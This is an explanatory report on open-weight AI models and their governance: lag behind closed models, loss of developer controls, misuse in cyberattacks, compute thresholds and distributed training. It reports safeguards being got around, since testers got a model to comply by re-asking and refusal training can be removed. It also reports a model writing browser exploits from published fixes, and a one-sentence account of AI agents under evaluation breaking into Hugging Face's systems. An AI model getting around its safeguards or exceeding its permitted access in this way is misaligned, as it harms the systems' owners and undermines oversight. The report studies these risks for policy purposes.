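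A chip in a data centre can read a model's weights once and use them to produce the next token for many customers at the same time. A person at home usually has only one conversation going, so each reading serves one user. This is one reason renting a model is often cheaper than buying the hardware to run it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

With many of the largest open models, the processor reads only some of the weights for each token. These mixture-of-experts models divide much of their network into sections called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. For example, a model might store 1 trillion parameters but use only 32 billion for each token.

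| | Ordinary model, 70 billion parameters | Mixture of experts, 1 trillion stored and 32 billion used |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits | 35 GB | 500 GB |
| Data read per token at 4 bits | 35 GB | 16 GB |
| Top speed at 400 GB a second | 11 tokens a second | 25 tokens a second |

The larger model is more than twice as fast but needs 14 times as much memory. All the experts have to be in memory because the router may pick different ones for the next token. A user could leave them on a solid-state drive, but a drive that reads 7 GB a second would take more than two seconds to read 16 GB for a single token.

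Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit companies with servers better than people with gaming PCs. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone take up about 1,400 GB, enough to fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s or 18 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The model is free to download, but few people own a machine that can run it well.

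### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can transfer some of the ability of a large model (the teacher) to a small one (the student). The answers often include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information than the chosen token alone. For example, the student can learn that "Sydney" is a likelier wrong answer than "Paris" to a question about Australia's capital.

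In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which has about 33 billion parameters. In scores collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's version got 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own version got 47%. DeepSeek's version was no larger, so it could run on the same graphics card. Part of the gain probably came from learning to write out long reasoning, which makes each answer slower.

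DeepSeek later distilled R1 into a model of about 8 billion parameters, which scored 61%, compared with 31% for GPT-4 in June 2023. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 4 GB, so an ordinary laptop can run it. The comparison rests on only one test and probably overstates the small model's relative ability, since its developers had two more years to learn how to do well on such questions.

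A company that hosts a teacher model can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions and close their accounts, but it has no control over a student model that somebody has already trained on the teacher's answers.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), an analysis by a machine-learning researcher, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the date the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

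| Open-weight model | Year | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

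Ergo scores the same as Claude Fable 5, which the US government's June 2026 order took offline, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher. Within five months of the order, anyone with the hardware could download a model with a higher overall score than Fable 5's, although the index doesn't specifically measure hacking ability.

Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The lag behind the best existing models is therefore probably longer. Estimates also vary by method. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

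Estimates of how far open models lag depend at least as much on the choice of tests as on the method. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public questions, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for work that nobody has turned into a test.

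The lag in hacking ability matters more to security agencies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag in 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

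AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up in this area. But it warned that the results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the big jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI used different tests, so its longer figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

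### How far models for a gaming PC trail the frontier

Most of the models in these comparisons need servers. For models that fit on a single gaming card, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025, and by late October 2026 it had not published a newer figure.

The researchers first worked out the largest model that Nvidia's best gaming card could hold at the time, which was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models below that size and another through the scores of frontier models, and measured how many months apart the lines were on average. The open models lagged by about 6 months on a combined index, 7 months on each of two sets of exam questions, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

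On LM Arena, the small models were also improving faster, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. But it left out models that only partly fit on the card, some of which would give better answers, though more slowly.

### What a developer can no longer control

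The six controls that a provider has over a hosted model all depend on requests passing through its servers. Once people have the weights, the developer loses all six controls. A company that rents the model out to others can still use most of them.

| Control | Model on the user's own computer | Model rented from a hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | Nobody needs an account | The host knows who is paying |
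| Logging | The developer receives no requests | The host can keep logs |
| Refusing requests | The user decides whether to install a filter | The host can add its own filter |
| Updating safeguards | The user can ignore a new version | The host can update its copy |
| Limiting regions | Files cross borders easily | The host can block a region |
| Withdrawing the model | Existing copies keep working | The host can stop offering it, but customers may find another |

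Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often undo this training.

AISI found that safeguards barely affected its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but complied when the testers asked a few more times.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of finished models, and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. Its assessment applies to models on those providers' servers, and it treats models on people's own computers as a gap in coverage. Laws that depend on the amount of computing used in training don't fill the gap, because they place no duties on people who run a finished model.

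### Attackers with cheap open models

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC blamed the wide availability of automated hacking tools, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. Security professionals had designed many of these tools to test their clients' defences.

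The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Local models should make such changes easier, since no provider can cut off an attacker who runs one. But the agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to hosted ones, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise would have happened if every developer had kept its weights private. The resale of access also shows that people can get around hosted providers' attempts to check who is using their models.

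Researchers at Epoch AI tested a more advanced use by giving GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, published fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, which many criminal groups could afford. Corrected code can become public before users receive the update, so attackers could use such a model during the delay. The experiment does not show that attackers have done this.

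Their lower cost also makes open models attractive to people who could get a closed one. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four in these simulations, but an attacker with many poorly defended targets may not need the strongest model.

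### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer's best opportunity to limit misuse is before it publishes a model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. This was a real reduction in capability, and Moonshot accepted a weaker product to get it. But the new model still scored 81%, compared with 33% for the company's previous model, so attackers gained far more from the release than Moonshot took away. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve, so a developer can probably achieve only a limited amount by leaving out material on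 attacks.

Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) links the curbs to growing fears about AI-powered attacks. Moonshot offered the model through its own apps for nearly two weeks before releasing the weights on 4 November, and during that time it could still have decided not to release them.

### Whether access control still matters

Access control is now largely pointless for older abilities, because anyone refused a hosted model can download another one. A person who wants help with ordinary programming, or with a well-known kind of attack, can get it from a model on a gaming PC, and no government or company can stop them.

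The strongest open models are much harder to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the same size class as Kimi K3, so it needs a server with well over 1,000 GB of fast memory. Smaller models fit on home computers but are slow for long tasks. AISI's simulated attacks allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a computer that wrote 11 tokens a second would take about 100 days to write that many. An attempt would take less time than that because models read faster than they write and much of the total is text they read, but an attacker would still have good reason to use a data centre.

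Many users of open models therefore pay hosting companies to run them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, one of the main hosts, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Governments can give orders to such hosts, although several offer the same model and some are abroad. Customers can also rent bare chips and load the weights themselves. The cloud company then knows who is renting the chips but doesn't normally see the requests.

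Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable work. A government that restricts access to a new model can therefore still deny people, for at least a few months, something they can't get elsewhere. AISI calls this period preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best models can fix flaws before attackers get models of similar ability.

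How useful the delay is depends on what defenders do with it. A software company can find and fix a flaw in a few weeks, so four to seven months is plenty of time. A hospital that can't easily replace its old equipment may still have the same flaw a year later, when a model able to exploit it may run on a gaming graphics card.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, argues for open weights. More than 250 companies and organisations signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many signatories would profit from wide use of open models, especially the chip makers and the companies that host models for others. OpenAI is a less obvious supporter because it sells access to hosted models, although it has also published open weights.

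The signatories argued that open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own model or depending on a single provider. They admitted that nobody can take back published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and outsiders can examine an open model for flaws. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since a closed model can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

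They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful attempts to copy closed models.

Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models and one of the signatories, had recent experience relevant to the defensive argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more.

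Henry Papadatos, who heads the AI safety organisation SaferAI, called that overstated. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving the example that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. AISI also describes publishing a model with strong hacking skills as a persistent and irreversible risk. It acknowledges benefits too, since users can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue, and some of AISI's own safety research needs access to weights.

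The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. When a volunteer finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can fix it, and most users want the fix. If researchers find that an open model is good at designing attacks, the people who most want that ability have no reason to install a safer version. The signatories also wanted protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time an open model has demonstrably caused harm, its developer can no longer withdraw it. The signatories did not propose a level of ability above which a company should keep its weights private.

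Their point about driving innovation overseas is stronger. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one is about three months behind, by Raschka's figures. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing weights, attackers could keep using Kimi and GLM, while American businesses that wanted an open model would have to use a foreign or old one.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a related argument from the perspective of poorer countries. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count of only 30 countries with public cloud data centres that offer the graphics chips used for AI. For many of the others, a small model running on their own servers is the most realistic way to have AI they control. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards unmonitored settings. He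 would prefer safeguards built into chips.

His evidence for that effect is thin. It includes a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around bans at work, but the tools were mostly hosted, and presumably few employees wanted to do anything dangerous. People who only want a convenient tool will probably accept a supervised alternative, but attackers are unlikely to.

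Supporters of open weights have so far prevailed in Washington. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated banning open models between July and September and decided against it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, signed the July letter. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models covers only certain closed ones.

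The omission leaves out the models for which an early review matters most, because their developers can't correct or withdraw them afterwards.

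## Training-compute thresholds and the falling cost of a given capability

Governments can also regulate a model before its release, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. The EU and several American states do this with training-compute thresholds, which impose extra legal duties on developers that use more than a set number of FLOP to train a model. Regulators can measure training compute, and it roughly tracks capability. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models lawmakers had in mind.

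### The thresholds and their legal effect

President Biden set the first threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

| Rule | Threshold | Duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | In force from October 2023 to January 2025 |
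| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information and report serious incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The company can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, the duties start once a developer has begun a training run of that size (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Most of them apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the disasters the law is meant to prevent, such as a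 cyberattack or biological weapon that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

California's law focuses on transparency and creates no new liability for harm, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). It doesn't stop a company from training a model or publishing its weights. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

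New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definitions and thresholds as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois also requires independent audits. The federal government has opposed such state laws, but a federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was circulating in Congress in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks said Anthropic had written the bill and complained that it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley".

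At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, training with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 9.4 million H100-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that costs about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million. California's revenue test exempts start-ups from most duties at either scale, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model.

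### Why lawmakers count computing

Lawmakers are mainly concerned with what a model can do, but nobody can test that until the model exists. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it will take, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives this as one of the main reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Another is that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

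The link to ability comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers measure its mistakes with a number called loss. For each token, they take the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and calculate

loss = −ln(probability)

and then average the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale (*e* raised to the power of the loss), so these two models have perplexities of 2 and 1.25.

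Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. GPT-3 models could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps partly reflect tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Either way, a regulator has reason to look closely at any unusually large model, because its developer may not know what it can do.

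The article therefore recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it. California has an update process, in which its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

Training-compute thresholds miss specialised models that need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold used only about a thousandth of that.

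### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that better training methods cut the requirement threefold every year. After *t* years it takes

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. After 4.2 years it will take 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold.

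A threefold fall each year is close to the older estimates, three of which appear in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that it fell fourfold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time to fall tenfold |
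|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.7 years |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are accurate, because Gundlach and colleagues worked backwards from the prices of open models, removing the effect of cheaper hardware, while Amodei's figure was a guess.

The dollar cost of training a model to a given capability falls faster than the FLOP required, because chips improve too. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this makes a given capability ten times cheaper in about 1.6 years. The few historical examples roughly fit this rate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the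 price. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. At 4.5 times a year, the largest runs go from meeting a threshold to exceeding it tenfold in about 18 months. A fixed threshold thus covers more companies over time, while a capability that once required a run above it comes to need only a run below it.

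### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code they had not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would have slowed, because each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of computing.

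These figures can't simply replace the threefold rate. Loss falls with better methods and with more computing, but only better methods reduce the FLOP needed for a fixed capability. OpenAI's data don't separate the two. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research. If so, the 2.1-year figure is too long.

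*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the break in the line to OpenAI catching up, a less dramatic explanation. On this view, the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then two years of research and a delayed increase in computing took effect together. The average over the whole period gives this some support. If loss fell at the older rate for a little over three years and at the newer one for about eight months, it fell by about 0.045 a year overall, or twice the older rate. That is still a real acceleration, but extrapolating from eight months of one company's data would be risky. Until someone separates the two causes, a regulator would be wise to assume that a threshold will be ten times too high within two years at most.

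### Ability that a FLOP count misses

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between them. Most of the improvement came after pretraining, from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to good scores. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

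Whether this later stage counts towards a threshold depends on the rule. The EU counts the compute used for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Most published estimates of training compute, however, cover only the final pretraining run.

No threshold counts the computing that people use when they run the finished model. Letting a model work longer, or try again, can raise its performance a great deal. Suppose that a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is

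1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

An attacker can run each attempt to see whether it succeeds, so failed attempts cost only money. But paying for more attempts helps only up to a point. In a paper on measuring models' abilities, METR (2026) cites evidence that newer models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

Developers can also adapt open weights that somebody else has trained, paying only for the extra training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated the result as a new model only if the adaptation took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4's entire training used. Similarly, a developer that distills another company's hosted model has no way of knowing how much computing went into the answers it collects.

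In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that companies should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. They would agree on a series of limits on loss and cross each one only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a FLOP count, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods.

Loss also has gaps as a measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Companies held to a limit on loss would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. A company could also artificially raise its model's loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme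 case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, but it could still be very capable.

Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores rose by 6.9 points a year for models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped only about half of the progress. The estimate is very uncertain (between 35% and 75% of the progress would have continued), and Ivanov doubts that it carries over to closed models. Still, the result suggests that regulators cannot rely on either loss or FLOP alone.

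### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, which lets small developers catch up with what the leaders could do before, and a performance effect, which keeps the leaders ahead. The table shows how the two combine at the threefold rate. It lists three developers with fixed budgets and converts each budget into the FLOP that would have been needed to get the same result in year 0.

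| Developer's actual budget | Year 0 | After 2.1 years | After 4.2 years | After 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (leading company) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (smaller company) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| 10²³ FLOP (research group) | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

At first, only the leading company can train a model with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in year 0. The smaller company can do so after 2.1 years and the research group after 6.3 years. But the leading company always has ten times as much effective compute as the smaller company and a thousand times as much as the research group.

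The real gap could be wider, because leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. It could also be narrower, because extra computing eventually stops helping with some tasks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader has little left to gain and others can catch up. These dates apply only to developers who train their own models. Anyone can skip the wait if a company publishes suitable weights.

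### Whether governing the frontier is enough

The performance effect supports a policy of watching only the leaders and raising the threshold as they advance. New dangers will usually appear first in the most expensive models, so a regulator that oversees a few companies will see them early. Those companies can warn the government and use models better than any attacker's to build defences. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, think such oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

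A dangerous capability does not become safer when better models exist. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can track the largest training runs as they grow. To keep smallpox out of a novice's hands, it has to track ever smaller developers as the computing needed for that capability falls.

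Toner, an AI policy researcher, compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by guarding enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A compute threshold that tracked a fixed capability would widen in the same way. If the compute needed for that capability fell threefold each year, the threshold would have to drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million at an illustrative current price.

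In some fields, defenders can use better models to counter attacks made with weaker ones. A company with the strongest model can look for flaws in its software before attackers do. Toner accepts this but treats it as one defence among several, because someone still has to put the defences in place. The advantage may not help much in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

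### Buying time for defences

Toner proposes instead using the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the staff of power companies and hospitals, build the new abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. A training-compute threshold mainly helps with forecasting, because it identifies which models the government should examine and developers must test.

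Toner was arguing against a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. She thinks each of these could be useful for a while, but that nobody can maintain them indefinitely without intrusive surveillance. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), and added that controls on access also block good uses.

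In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They contrast this with resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which relies on many separate defences. Their example is programs that find software flaws automatically. These programs have beaten human experts for years and anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who used them to test their own systems.

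The precedent is encouraging but not decisive. Defenders had time to adopt those tools, and the paper concedes that teenagers could take down major websites for a period in the internet's early years. It also concedes that governments have a poor record on resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies can take a single order. That record is a serious weakness in a policy meant to be the main defence.

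In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to work on these problems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and conclude that resilience "must become central". Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Toner wants only limited delays, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much effort the delays deserve.

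Toner wrote in 2025 that she doubts buffers would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. The recent fall in loss makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

### Is the delay long enough? The case of software attacks

An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has already turned a published Firefox security fix into a working attack, which makes this a good capability to test. In hacking generally, open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months. This lag is much shorter than the 2.1 years that would be expected from falling training costs, because attackers can download a model that somebody else paid to train.

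Whether the delay is enough depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose owners fix a constant share of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. The rates below are illustrative.

| Share fixed each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a browser that updates itself) | 6% | 1% | Almost none |
| 10% (a company with a slow IT department) | 66% | 48% | 7% |
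| 2% (old hospital equipment) | 92% | 87% | 60% |

Seven months is ample for the browser, but even the full 2.1 years would leave 60% of the hospital's machines open to attack, compared with 87% after 7 months. Fixing machines at the company's rate would cut that share to 48% within the original 7 months. In cases like this, money spent on faster repairs achieves more than a longer delay, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan.

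Real organisations seem to be slow. The attackers that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed from September 2026 were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which defenders had had time to fix. More warning would not have helped the defenders much unless they had acted on it.

Biological weapons are a harder test. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun. She suggested better screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan were still recommending in 2026. They argue that an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to obtain. This gives defenders more places to intervene than against a cyberattack, but a single failure could be far worse, and a vaccine takes much longer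 to distribute than a software update.

Heim and Pilz think governments should prepare ways to substantially delay the spread of capabilities that are this hard to defend against, including tighter control over access to computing. Such control requires governments to know who is training a model and where, which has been fairly easy while a large training run needed one very large data centre.

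## How AI models are trained across distant sites

A large training run normally needs one very large data centre because its chips exchange data every few seconds. Engineers have found ways to exchange less data, less often, so one run can now span sites thousands of kilometres apart. A large company can link its own data centres, mainly by buying fast enough cables. Independent participants can also pool their hardware over the internet, which is called decentralised training. Their largest runs so far took about a thousandth of the computing used to train frontier models.

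### Why the chips are normally close together

Developers train a model on one batch of data at a time. Usually, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes part of the batch and calculates how every weight should change to improve the predictions. The groups then average their proposed changes and all apply the result, which keeps their copies identical for the next batch.

There is one proposed change for every weight, so the exchange is enormous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits for each change. In every batch, a participant has to send and receive

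2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits

Sending the data for one batch takes about 8 days at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. The model needs about 235,000 batches, so the whole run would take around 5,000 years. Cables in a data centre carry thousands of times more data than a home connection, and a cluster uses many of them at once.

Ordinary training also depends on every machine staying connected. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the decentralised training company Pluralis Research, explains that standard software fixes the list of machines at the start. If one disappears during an exchange, the whole job stops and must restart from the last saved copy. Even in Meta's data centre, the training of Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Home computers join and leave far more often.

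### One company linking its own data centres

A rich company can keep exchanging data after every batch if it builds faster lines between its sites. It would use several sites because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable connects them.

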